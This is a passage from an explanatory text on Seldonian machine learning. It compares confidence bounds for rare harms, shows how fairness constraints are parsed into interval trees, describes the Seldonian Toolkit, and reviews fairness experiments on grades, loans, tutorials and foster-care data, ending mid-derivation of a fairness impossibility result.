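The t-test appears to need far less data than Hoeffding's bound, but it allows one more harm per thousand cases than the exact binomial bound.

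### A reassuring experiment about lower bounds

In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues measured how often three kinds of bound fail. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long tail of large values, and computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from each. They ran 100,000 trials, with samples of 20 to 2,000 observations, and counted an error when the lower bound exceeded the true mean.

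The bound with guaranteed coverage, a variant of Maurer and Pontil's that caps very large values, never made an error. The t bound's error rate was below the allowed 5% in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. On this evidence, the t bound looks like a safe choice whose only drawback is that it wastes some data when samples are small.

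But these were lower bounds, which fail when the sample mean is much too high. With a long right tail, that happens when the sample contains several very large values. Those values also raise the standard deviation, which widens the margin and helps offset the high mean.

An upper bound fails when the sample mean is much too low. This happens when the sample misses the tail, which also makes the standard deviation too small, so the margin is too narrow to make up for the low mean. In simulations by Phan and colleagues, the upper t bound at δ = 0.05 failed more than 5% of the time in small samples from both a right-skewed distribution and a uniform one.

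### When no harm turns up in the sample

Rare harms are an extreme case of a right-skewed distribution, since nearly all outcomes are 0 and a few are 1. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 1 harmful decision in 2,000, and the candidate model's true rate is 1 in 1,000, twice the limit. The probability of seeing no harm in 1,000 safety cases is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both 0, so the t bound on the harm rate is also 0 and the algorithm returns the model. The algorithm therefore has a 37% chance of returning this unsafe model, although the user asked for a failure probability of at most 5%.

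A model only slightly over the limit would pass 61% of the time. The bootstrap doesn't fix this, because resampling 1,000 zeros always gives 1,000 zeros. Candidate selection makes all-zero samples more likely, because a search that predicts a t-test's result will favor models with no harms in the candidate data.

This mistake doesn't happen with bounds that have guaranteed coverage. After 1,000 cases without harm, the exact binomial bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003, six times the limit. Even with the largest permitted bet, the gambler turns 1 unit into only 1.65 after 1,000 harmless cases in a row, far short of the 20 needed.

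Phan and colleagues mention a common rule that the t-test is adequate for samples larger than 30, though they add that the right number depends on the setting. For harms, a better guide than sample size alone is the number of harms expected if the model were exactly at the limit, which is the number of safety cases times the limit. In the original hospital example, this expected number is 50, and the t-test passes a model just over the limit in about 6% of samples. That rate rises to about 12% when the expected number is 5, and to 61% in the last example, where the expected number is 0.5.

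### Is an approximate test good enough?

The main argument for quasi-Seldonian algorithms is that they need less data. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues argue that a user with too little data even for an approximate test shouldn't drop the constraint and train an ordinary model, because a lack of data doesn't oblige anyone to use a method with no guarantee.

They also mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm may return a model as long as nobody could use the available data to show with high confidence that it is unfair. This standard would protect the developer against a charge of negligence, but with little data almost any model would meet it. They see quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a middle ground between this standard and strict Seldonian algorithms. When harms are rare, however, the t-test can come close to the weaker standard, since a model can pass simply because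 the sample contains no evidence against it.

Their 2015 paper also defends the t-test on the grounds that all these bounds assume the future resembles the past. If that isn't quite true, the additional error from treating the sample mean as normal may be minor by comparison. This is reasonable when the t-test's real error rate is 6%, but not when it is 37% or 61%. Besides, although no bound can remove the error from a changing world, a better one can remove the error from the normal approximation.

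The argument from scarce data is also weaker than it was in 2019, at least for outcomes within a modest range. Hoeffding's inequality accounted for much of the data that a strict guarantee required. A model with no observed harms needs about 6 million cases to pass a limit of 1 in 2,000 with Hoeffding's bound, 17,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound and 6,000 with the exact binomial bound. It could pass with far fewer using the t-test, but with fewer than 6,000 cases the t-test can't keep the failure probability at 5%.

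For yes-or-no harms, there is little reason to use the t-test. For severity scores and other outcomes in a known range, Gaffke's bound and the newer betting methods now give guaranteed bounds that are much tighter than Hoeffding's. The t-test remains defensible when the sample is large and rare, extreme outcomes don't dominate the mean, as with the average error in predicted grades. It is also defensible when the outcomes have no useful upper limit, or one so large that every guaranteed bound is uninformative, as long as a mistake would be tolerable and the designer states which approximation the algorithm makes.

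The t-test is a risky default, though, because a user worried about safety may well want to limit a rare and serious harm, like the missed tumors in the earlier example with a 0.1% limit. An algorithm that uses the t-test could at least return no model when the safety data set is too small to show that the limit is met, even if it contains no harms. At δ = 0.05, the data set would need at least about 3 divided by the limit, or 3,000 tumors in this example.

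The hospital has to choose a bound before looking at the safety data, because computing several and reporting one that passes is another case of multiple comparisons. It can use the candidate data to choose the bound and to try different values of λ for the first bet.

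## How does a user write a constraint that can be tested?

Hoeffding's inequality, the t-test and the newer bounds all apply to the mean of a single list of outcomes. They work directly for the hospital's limit on harmful decisions, because a harm rate is such a mean. It is harder to apply them to a limit on the gap between two groups. If the hospital wants the model to make needless admissions at similar rates for men and women, no single patient's outcome is an estimate of the difference between those rates.

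### A statistic or an expression

Thomas and colleagues built two interfaces for this in 2019. In their regression algorithm, the user supplies a sample statistic ĝ(θ, D), a formula that the algorithm can compute from the data. The constraint function is its expected value:

g(θ) = E[ĝ(θ, D)].

In the experiment on university grades, the undesirable behavior was a difference of more than 0.05 grade points between the average prediction errors for men and for women. To measure this difference, a user could pair men with women at random and subtract the woman's prediction error from the man's in each pair. Each pair gives one outcome, and the mean over all pairs is the difference between the two averages. Because either group could have the higher average error, the user would write one constraint for each direction.

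The reinforcement learning algorithm in the same paper has a similar interface. The user scores each recorded outcome, such as −1 if something bad happened and 0 otherwise, and g is how much lower the average score would be under the new policy than under the old one.

The bounds require an unbiased estimate, meaning one whose average over many samples is the true value, but some constraints use quantities that have none. Thomas and colleagues give the example of disparate impact, which machine learning researchers define through the ratio of two groups' rates of positive predictions. Absolute values cause a similar problem. If men and women have the same true rate, their rates in a sample will still differ by chance, so the observed absolute gap is above zero on average.

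The classification algorithm therefore has a second interface, in which the user types an expression. Its building blocks are constants, operators and base variables, which are quantities that the data can estimate without bias. One base variable is the false positive rate among women. In the hospital, a false positive is a needless admission, and the false positive rate is the share of patients the model would admit among those who didn't need it. A limit of 0.10 on the gap between men and women looks like this:

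```
abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) - 0.10
```

The notation `| [M]` means "among men", and the value of the expression is g.

The tolerance of 0.10 is necessary because a sample can't establish that two rates are exactly equal, as many definitions of fairness require. The confidence interval for the gap always extends above zero. Thomas and colleagues added tolerances to five such definitions. For demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions, they allowed a gap of 0.15.

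### From the expression to a bound on g

The algorithm first turns the expression into a tree, with the base variables and constants at the ends of the branches:

```
            minus
           /     \
         abs     0.10
          |
        minus
       /     \
  FPR, men   FPR, women
```

It then divides δ among the base variables and computes a confidence interval for each from the safety data. It combines the intervals at each operator, working up the tree, until it has an interval for g. The upper end of that interval is U, and the model passes if U is zero or less.

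If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, the rules are:

| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| x + y | from a + c to b + d |
| x − y | from a − d to b − c |
| x · y | from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| x / y, if zero is not between c and d | from the smallest to the largest of a/c, a/d, b/c and b/d |
| abs(x) | from a to b if a ≥ 0; from −b to −a if b ≤ 0; otherwise from 0 to the larger of −a and b |
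| max(x, y) | from max(a, c) to max(b, d) |

The rule for the minimum is the same as for the maximum, with min in place of max.

Each rule gives an interval that contains the true result whenever x and y lie in their own intervals. The interval for g can therefore miss the true value only if at least one base variable's interval does. By the union bound, the probability that this happens is at most the sum of the base variables' individual miss probabilities, which is δ. This holds even if the same patients contribute to several base variables, because the union bound doesn't require independence.

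Division needs care when the denominator's interval includes zero. Suppose the men's rate lies between 0.04 and 0.10 and the women's between 0 and 0.08. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is at least 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, but it has no upper limit. A constraint that this ratio must not exceed 2 would fail, while a constraint that it must be at least 0.4 would pass. If the women's interval ran from −0.01 to 0.08, the ratio would have no lower limit either, and both constraints would fail. Hoeffding's bound and the t-test can produce intervals that extend below zero, so a designer should cut them off at zero, since no rate is negative.

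### One constraint, worked through

Suppose the safety data contain 400 men and 200 women who didn't need to be admitted. The candidate model would admit 80 of the men and 30 of the women, so the observed rates are 0.20 and 0.15. The permitted gap is 0.10. The algorithm splits δ, which is 0.05, into 0.025 for each rate.

A two-sided Hoeffding interval extends the same distance above and below the observed rate. With δ = 0.025 and m people, that half-width is √( ln(2/0.025) / (2m) ), which is 0.074 for the men and 0.105 for the women. Going up the tree:

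1. The men's rate lies between 0.126 and 0.274, and the women's between 0.045 and 0.255.
2. The men's rate minus the women's lies between 0.126 − 0.255 = −0.129 and 0.274 − 0.045 = 0.229.
3. The absolute gap lies between 0 and 0.229.
4. Subtracting 0.10 gives a g between −0.10 and 0.129.

U is 0.129, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", although the observed gap of 0.05 is only half of what the hospital permits.

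### Where the interval gets too wide

Most of the excess width comes from step 2, which subtracts the lowest plausible rate for women from the highest plausible rate for men. The half-widths therefore add up to 0.179, even though the two samples are independent and their errors often partly cancel.

A designer can use this by treating the difference as a single quantity. Hoeffding's inequality also covers a difference between two independent sample means, with a margin in one direction of

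√( (1/m₁ + 1/m₂) ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

For the hospital this is 0.106, so the gap may be as large as 0.156. Each direction can use the full δ, as with any two separate constraints.

A user who keeps the separate intervals can apply the same reasoning by writing two constraints, one for men minus women and one for women minus men, so that the algorithm can use one-sided bounds. The first constraint needs only an upper bound for men and a lower bound for women, each with an error probability of 2.5%, compared with 1.25% for each end of each interval in the original version. This lowers the largest plausible gap from 0.229 to 0.214.

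Dividing δ unequally between the groups barely improves the result here. The smaller group has the wider interval and so benefits more from a larger share of δ, but the best division, about 0.030 for the women and 0.020 for the men, changes the result only from 0.2287 to 0.2283. Hoeffding's margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ, so even large changes in δ have little effect. If the men's rate were known almost exactly, giving the women the whole δ would narrow their interval by only about 8%.

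*Variants*, the documentation of an independent implementation, describes two more ways to waste δ. A simple program might halve δ at every operator with two branches, so the constant 0.10 in the hospital's expression would receive half of it, even though a constant has no uncertainty and needs no share. The program might also compute a separate interval each time the same base variable appears. If those intervals had shares of δ/2, δ/4 and δ/8, a single interval with 7δ/8 could replace all three and be narrower than any of them.

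Repeating a variable can also make the interval wider than necessary, whatever the value of δ, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the variable has the same value each time it appears. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then x − x is zero, but the rule for subtraction gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. Suppose the hospital wants to limit how much lower the women's rate is as a fraction of the men's. It could type this as (men − women)/men or as 1 − women/men, which are equal. With the intervals above, the first form gives an upper bound of 1.82, although the fraction can't exceed 1. The second form uses each rate once and gives 0.83. *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) reports the same effect for causal estimates built from many probabilities, where a factored formula gives a tighter interval than the expanded one.

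A constraint can repeat a variable without loosening the bound. The usual ratio constraint, 0.8 − min(men/women, women/men), uses each group's rate twice. If both rates are positive, its upper bound is still as tight as the intervals for the two rates allow, because the lowest possible value of the minimum is the lower of the two ratios' lowest possible values.

The table compares the remedies for the hospital's 600 patients.

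| Method | Largest plausible gap |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals, half of δ wasted on the constant | 0.242 |
| Hoeffding intervals, equal shares | 0.229 |
| Hoeffding intervals, best unequal shares | 0.228 |
| Hoeffding bounds, one constraint per direction | 0.214 |
| Hoeffding on the difference itself, one constraint per direction | 0.156 |
| Exact binomial intervals, equal shares | 0.151 |
| Normal approximation on the difference itself, one constraint per direction | 0.103 |

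None of them gets below 0.10, so even the approximate test would not return this model. If the observed rates and the proportions of men and women stayed the same in a larger sample, the model would pass with about 7,700 patients using the equal-share Hoeffding intervals, but with about 2,700 using the Hoeffding bound on the difference. Choosing a better bound, or bounding the difference directly, helps a designer much more than tuning the shares of δ.

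### The Seldonian Toolkit

Users don't have to program any of this themselves. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents free software with three parts. The Engine, a Python library, builds the tree, selects a candidate and runs the safety test. The Experiments Library runs an algorithm repeatedly on data sets of different sizes and plots its accuracy, how often it returns a model, and how often that model breaks the constraint. A graphical interface lets users assemble constraints by dragging blocks, and they can start from five ready-made fairness definitions.

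The hospital's expression already follows the Engine's notation. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, a constraint can contain the four arithmetic operators, the functions min, max, abs and exp, numbers, and the names of built-in measures such as the mean squared error or the true positive rate. Users can also write an inequality, such as `0.88 <= TPR`, and the Engine moves everything to one side. In prediction tasks, but not in reinforcement learning, they can restrict a measure to people who belong to several groups at once, as in `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` for women in one racial category.

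The Engine avoids several of the wasteful steps described above. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's programmer reference page, *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, the Engine divides δ equally among the distinct base variables unless the user sets the shares by hand. It also computes only the upper and lower bounds it needs. If an operation such as 0/0 leaves a bound undefined, the Engine replaces a lower bound with minus infinity and an upper bound with plus infinity, so the model can't pass because of a calculation error. During candidate selection, the Engine uses the same tree and by default doubles the margin of each base variable.

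By default, the Seldonian Toolkit treats the difference between two groups as two separate base variables. A developer who wants to bound the difference directly can write a custom base node, a new kind of base variable with its own method for computing bounds.

The user is also responsible for choosing the bound. Seldonian ML's tutorial on fair credit scoring uses Student's t-test, which makes its algorithms quasi-Seldonian. That test is unreliable for a small group with few or no false positives, as it is for rare harms.

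As of September 2026, the toolkit supports regression, classification and reinforcement learning, but only with parametric models, which have a fixed set of adjustable numbers. These include neural networks but not random forests, which the Experiments Library can use only for comparison. Seldonian ML still lists training a model through the graphical interface, without programming, as a future feature.

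### Difference or ratio?

The same fairness idea can lead to very different constraints. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, compared the two usual forms. For groups with rates M₀ and M₁, they define

difference = |M₁ − M₀|,

ratio gap = 1 − min(M₁/M₀, M₀/M₁) = difference / max(M₀, M₁).

The difference and the ratio gap are both zero when the rates are equal. Because no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is always at least as large as the difference, so a limit on the ratio gap also limits the difference. However, the ratio gap can be large even when the difference is small. Suppose a model for predicting crime wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as high-risk. The difference is only 0.01, but the ratio gap is 0.5 because a Black person is twice as likely to be mislabeled.

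The choice between limiting a difference and limiting a ratio matters most when rates are close to zero. Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million random models for each of several prediction tasks, using data on criminal defendants and on politicians' statements. When the models weren't given a person's group, the differences in error rates tended to be small, but the ratio gaps ranged from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference can therefore be easy to meet without making the model noticeably fairer. For overall accuracy, which stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, the two measures were almost proportional, so the choice mattered little.

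They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five research groups that had trained models with one of these measures why they chose it. All five had used the difference because earlier papers did.

The ratio has a weakness too, because it depends on whether the user measures an outcome or its opposite. In the crime example, the model correctly clears 98% of Black people and 99% of white people who pose no risk. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, so the model would appear almost perfectly fair under a constraint on that ratio. The difference is 0.01 whichever outcome the user measures. A user who chooses the ratio should apply it to the rate of the harmful outcome, especially if that outcome is rare.

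Yeh and colleagues leave open whether difference limits and ratio limits need different amounts of data. For rare outcomes, under the interval rules, the strictness of the limit seems to matter more than its form. Suppose two groups of equal size both have an observed rate of 2%, and the algorithm uses the same Hoeffding intervals as before. The algorithm needs about 880 people per group to show that the difference is at most 0.10, and about 444,000 per group to show that the ratio of the rates is at least 0.8. But the 0.10 limit would allow a rate of 2% in one group and 12% in the other. With a difference limit of 0.004, which is about as strict as the ratio limit at these rates, the algorithm would need about 548,000 people per group.

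The requirement that the ratio be at least 0.8 is sometimes called the four-fifths rule, after a guideline in American employment law. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize software toolkits for including the rule without its legal context. Thomas and colleagues caution that their definition of disparate impact may not match the legal one.

### What an expression can't capture

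An expression can only limit quantities that depend on means, and the safety data must contain the information needed to estimate them. A user therefore can't require that something hold in every case. The hospital can limit the share of patients the model harms, but it can't require that the model never harm anyone, because a thousand harmless cases don't show that the next will be harmless. Individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, has the same problem if it has to hold for every possible pair of people. The user could instead limit the share of similar pairs that the model treats differently.

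Some limits on medians and other percentiles can be rewritten as limits on rates. For example, limiting the median error to 10 is the same as requiring that at most half of the errors exceed 10. A limit on the gap between two groups' medians can't be rewritten this way, because neither median is known in advance. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes is also not a simple combination of means. Such quantities need their own confidence bounds, which a developer could add to the toolkit as custom base nodes.

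Other quantities are means but can't be estimated from the available records. If the hospital never learns what happened to the patients it sent home, it can't estimate how many of them needed admission. If it doesn't record patients' sex, it can't compare men with women.

A harm that is hard to define mathematically may still be testable if people can recognize it. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. Few users could write a formula that identifies such an injury from the robot's movements, but people can label the recorded games in which one occurs. The algorithm can then limit the share of harmful games. The guarantee applies to the harm as labeled, including any mistakes in the labels.

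## How well do fairness guarantees hold for predictions and one-step decisions?

Most experiments with these constraints concern fairness between groups of people, and the simplest involve one prediction or decision per person. The evidence comes from students' grades, a tutoring study, loans, criminal records and foster care.

### Five measures of fairness

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues tested their classification algorithm on five fairness measures. Each compares two groups on a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a student's grade average will be above 3.0. The measures use the false positive rate (FPR), the positive rate (the share of people for whom the model predicts "yes"), and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of people whose true answer is "yes" but for whom the model predicts "no", out of all people whose true answer is "yes".

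| Measure | What should be similar in both groups | A typical g |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | positive rate | gap in positive rates − ε |
| Disparate impact | positive rate, compared as a ratio | 0.8 − lower rate / higher rate |
| Equal opportunity | FNR | gap in FNR − ε |
| Predictive equality | FPR | gap in FPR − ε |
| Equalized odds | FNR and FPR | gap in FNR + gap in FPR − ε |

The user picks the tolerance ε (epsilon).

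The first two measures ignore whether the predictions are correct. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men actually earn more than 3.0. A perfect classifier makes no errors, so it satisfies the last three measures. But its positive rates differ by 0.20 and have a ratio of 0.67, so it violates a demographic parity limit of 0.15 and a disparate impact limit of 0.8.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's grade point average over the first three semesters from nine entrance exam scores. They trained three standard models: a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest. All three notably overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. This would happen if women tend to earn better grades than men with the same exam scores. A university that used such predictions for admissions would turn away some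 women in favor of men who go on to do worse.

The two Seldonian variants kept men's and women's average errors within the required 0.05 grade points of each other with approximately 95% probability. One variant also penalized this gap during training. Because the limit applies to errors rather than predictions, a model that meets it can still predict higher grades for women if women earn them.

The word "approximately" is there because both variants use the t-test. Hoeffding's inequality would have been too loose, even with this many students. If grades run from 0 to 4, half of the students are women and 80% of the records are safety data, its margin on the gap is about 0.105, so even a model with an observed gap of zero would fail. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 190,000 students.

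In the classification experiment, the algorithms predicted whether each student's average would be above 3.0. Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials with δ = 0.05 and varied the amount of training data. They compared their algorithms with ordinary classifiers and with two methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each in several settings.

- **Violations:** the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers were the only ones that reliably enforced all five measures. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each behaved unfairly under at least one.
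- **Accuracy:** the Seldonian classifiers lost no significant accuracy.
- **Solution rate:** they needed what Thomas and colleagues call a reasonable amount of data before they returned a model, while the other methods always returned one.

Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints are designed to make a classifier fairer during training, but neither guarantees that the classifier will stay within a limit on new people with a probability the user sets. Exceeding the 5% line therefore doesn't violate a guarantee, but it matters to users who assumed that a method designed for fairness would keep to the limit anyway.

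All the trials used the same student records, so they show that the statistical guarantees hold for this population, but not that a model certified on these students would be fair at another university.

### When only the chosen action has an outcome

The university eventually learns every student's grades, whatever the model predicted, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Researchers call problems like the bank's contextual bandits. For each person, a policy uses some information (the context) to choose an action, and the reward depends on both. Nobody observes the rewards of the other actions. In the offline version, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records made under an earlier policy.

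*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) introduced RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for this setting. It uses the same typed expressions, candidate selection and safety test as before, but estimates a new policy's rewards by importance sampling, which reweights the recorded rewards.

Metevier and colleagues prove the usual limit on unfair policies and also prove that RobinHood is consistent. If at least one policy satisfies the constraints by some margin, the probability that the algorithm returns a policy approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. The proof also requires some smoothness conditions and estimates that converge to the true values. Consistency rules out an algorithm that is safe only because it always returns "No Solution Found", but the result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

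Users can also define fairness in less familiar ways. Metevier and colleagues imagine a program that teaches people in Maryland and Mississippi about personal finance. Mean income in 2015 was $75,847 in Maryland and $40,593 in Mississippi, and no tutorial is likely to close that gap. A fairer requirement is that the result for people in each state be within $500 of the best that any available policy could achieve for them.

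This constraint contains an unknown maximum, which the algorithm can bound without dividing δ to correct for multiple comparisons. It can compute an upper bound for each policy at confidence 1 − δ and take the largest. The result is too low only if the bound for the best policy is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. Errors in the other bounds can only push the largest one up. With many policies, however, the result may be very loose.

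A custom formula can also be wrong. As printed, the equalized odds formula in Metevier and colleagues' appendix compares the women's false positive rate with the men's true positive rate, and the men's false positive rate with the women's true positive rate. A perfect classifier has false positive rates of 0 and true positive rates of 1, so its g would be 2 − ε, the worst possible value. A classifier that tosses a coin would get −ε and pass. This looks like a slip in the text, but an algorithm given this formula would enforce it with high confidence.

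### Tutorials, loans and criminal records

For their first experiment, Metevier and colleagues ran a user study with an invented mathematical operator, $. To compute A$B, divide A by 10, round up, and multiply by B, so 16$4 is 8. Participants read a tutorial about the operator and then answered ten questions. One tutorial explained it with code and examples, and another explained it confusingly. A third gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one.

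The policy had to choose tutorials that led to high scores. The constraints compared each gender's expected score under the new policy with the average score in that gender's records. One version of the experiment used two tutorials and 1,988 records. The other used all three tutorials and 2,581 records, from 1,403 women and 1,178 men. The researchers reweighted these 2,581 records to imitate a population of 80% men.

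Reweighting the population toward men raises the average score of the biased third tutorial. Suppose everyone scores 7 after the first tutorial, while men score 9 and women 2 after the third. In a balanced population, the first tutorial has the higher average, 7 against 5.5. With 80% men, the third tutorial's average rises to 7.6. If everyone must get the same tutorial, an algorithm that maximizes the average score would then select the third, which misinforms women.

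The second experiment used the Statlog German credit data. In one version, the approval rates for men and women could differ by at most 0.23. Metevier and colleagues ran 50 trials with roughly 90 to 400 training records. With more data, RobinHood's reward came closer to that of two comparison methods, an established bandit algorithm and a version of RobinHood with no safety test. But the comparison methods also began to return fair policies very quickly. A tolerance of 0.23 would allow a bank to approve 70% of men and 47% of women, and the most profitable policies apparently stayed within that limit even without a safety test. This version therefore shows that the guarantee reduced reward only slightly, but not that it was needed to produce fair policies.

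In another version, the lower approval rate had to be at least 0.8 times the higher one. RobinHood kept its failure rate within the permitted 5% and returned policies given a reasonable amount of data. The competing algorithms included some that learn one decision at a time, so the researchers had to simulate the rewards of loans that were never made. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

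The third experiment used criminal recidivism data from the news organization ProPublica and constrained how often the policy took a given action for different racial groups. Metevier and colleagues report that RobinHood produced fair policies in all three applications, with performance competitive with other bandit algorithms. One referee noticed that the other algorithms' failure rates fell toward RobinHood's as the data grew. RobinHood's advantage was largest in small samples, where relying on an untested policy is riskiest.

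Another referee, in the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS published for *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), asked why RobinHood returns "No Solution Found" when it could return a policy that acts at random. Such a policy treats both groups alike, which can be proved without data. This works for demographic parity and for limits on gaps in error rates, but not for the tutoring constraints, because random tutorials might lower a group's scores. A bank would also probably rather keep its old policy than approve loans by coin toss. When a random policy is acceptable, the user can name it as the fallback.

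### A faster search, without the guarantee

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy that chooses when to send each patient a reminder to pick up a prescription. In the paper's data, women picked up prescriptions more often than men. Training a policy only to raise the overall pickup rate widened this gap.

They criticize RobinHood for treating candidate selection as a black box. It tests settings of the policy's parameters and uses only the resulting scores, which makes it hard to use with large data sets or policies with many parameters. They also say that its high-probability guarantee can make it too conservative, so that it gives up a lot of reward for fairness.

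Guo and colleagues' own method uses gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the reward. It penalizes the gap in each direction and adjusts the weights of the two penalties during training. If the women's average reward exceeds the men's by more than ε, the weight on that direction rises; otherwise it falls. The researchers report that the method reduced the gap while keeping overall performance competitive, on the reminder data and on bandit problems they made from classification data sets. One of RobinHood's referees had suggested a similar comparison in 2019.

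The criticism of the search is fair but applies only to candidate selection. Guo and colleagues prove that their training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but they don't bound the probability that the final policy exceeds ε on new patients. A designer could use their method to pick a candidate and then run a safety test on separate data. The complaint about conservatism is harder to answer, because any test that limits unsafe policies will reject some safe ones.

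They also point out a danger in limiting the gap between groups. If the penalty becomes too large, the method gives one group's reward a negative weight and narrows the gap by making that group worse off. They suggest capping the weights. A Seldonian algorithm with only a gap constraint could also return a policy that harms the better-off group, since g is the same whether the gap narrows by helping one group or harming the other. Constraints like those in the tutoring study, which compare each group with its own past results, prevent this.

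### Harm that appears later

A decision that looks fair when it is made can still harm people over the following years. A loan that the applicant can't repay may leave them with less savings than a refusal would. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, call such later effects the delayed impact of a prediction. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), needs only records of what happened after an existing model made its predictions, whereas earlier methods needed a formula for how predictions affect people's later lives.

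Each record contains a person's features, true label and group, the old model's prediction, and a measured impact I, such as the savings rate two years later. The constraint for a group A is

g(θ) = τ − E[I under model θ | group A],

where τ (tau) can be the group's average impact in the records. The new model is acceptable if the group does at least as well under it. ELF estimates the expected impact by importance sampling and then runs the usual safety test. It assumes that a given prediction has the same effect on a given person whichever model made it.

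Weber and colleagues tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether each person would have a full-time job. The researchers altered these labels to make employment depend on race, and they generated the delayed impacts themselves:

I = α · prediction + (1 − α) · random noise,

where a prediction of employment counts as 1 and the noise has a different distribution for white and Black youth. There was one constraint for each race, each with δ = 0.1, and another that required an accuracy of at least 75%.

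In the main experiment, α was 0.9, so predictions largely determined the impact. Across 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated an impact constraint. It returned no model when given fewer than 1,000 records, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, against more than 90% for the methods it was compared with, but the gap shrank with more data.

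The comparison methods were Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, a quasi-Seldonian algorithm enforcing the usual fairness measures, and plain logistic regression. All of them always violated the impact constraint for Black youth, and they violated the one for white youth often or always. None was designed to satisfy the impact constraints, so these failures are weak evidence about the methods' quality. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm is the most instructive case because it failed despite having a safety test, which checked the usual fairness measures instead of impact.

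The generated impacts also make the task simpler than it sounds. The noise doesn't depend on the model, so a group's average impact can rise only if the model predicts employment more often for that group. Apart from sampling error, each constraint therefore requires the new model to predict employment for the group at least as often as the old one did, whether or not the predictions are correct. ELF succeeded in inferring this from the records without access to the formula. But real impacts might depend on whether a prediction is correct, or a prediction of unemployment might help someone by bringing them financial aid.

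When Weber and colleagues lowered α, ELF still never returned an unfair model, but it needed more data to separate the predictions' effect from noise, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 84% in the harder cases. They also warn that long-term outcomes take a long time to collect, by which point predictions may no longer affect people the way they did a decade ago.

### Guarantees for models that don't exist yet

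Sometimes the user doesn't know what the data will be used for. A hospital might turn each patient's record into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and share only those numbers with other organizations, which then train their own models. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) sets out a Seldonian constraint for this case, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) develops it further. If φ (phi) is the model that produces the representation, then

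g(φ) = (largest demographic parity gap that any later model could have) − ε.

Demographic parity suits this setting because it depends only on the later model's predictions, whereas equal opportunity would also require the true labels for a task that nobody has chosen yet.

A limit on the gap of every possible later model can be tested by bounding how accurately any model can guess a patient's sex from the representation. A later yes-or-no model divides the possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region, and its gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who fall in the "yes" region. The model with the largest gap is therefore also the best at guessing a patient's sex. If there are as many men as women, a limit of ε = 0.10 means that no model can guess a patient's sex correctly from the representation more than 55% of the time.

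The adversarial inference in the 2025 paper's title uses a model, called an adversary, that tries to recover the group from the representation. The representation is unfair if the adversary succeeds too often. Because a better adversary might succeed where this one fails, a guarantee also requires a reason to believe that no other model could do much better.

The protection is broad, but it can limit accuracy. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease. A perfect diagnosis would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, so if the gap is limited to ε = 0.10, no later model could diagnose the disease perfectly from these numbers.

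### Definitions that can't hold together

Two results from 2017 show why even the best algorithm may fail if a user who can't decide between fairness definitions requires all of them.

Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Her result involves a sixth measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If p is the share of a group whose true answer is yes, then

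FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates (p) but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positive errors or never correctly predicts "yes". This follows from the definitions of these quantities, so it holds for any classifier.

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and 500 of the older and 200 of the younger ones need admission. In each group, the model admits 80% of those who need it, and 80% of its admissions are correct. It therefore admits 400 older patients correctly and 100 needlessly, and 160 younger patients correctly and 40 needlessly. The false positive rate is 100/500 = 20% for older patients and 40/800 = 5% for younger ones.

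Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 0.3, 30% turn out to be positive. The average score of the truly positive people, y, should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of the truly negative people, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to p, so

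p · y + (1 − p) · x = p.

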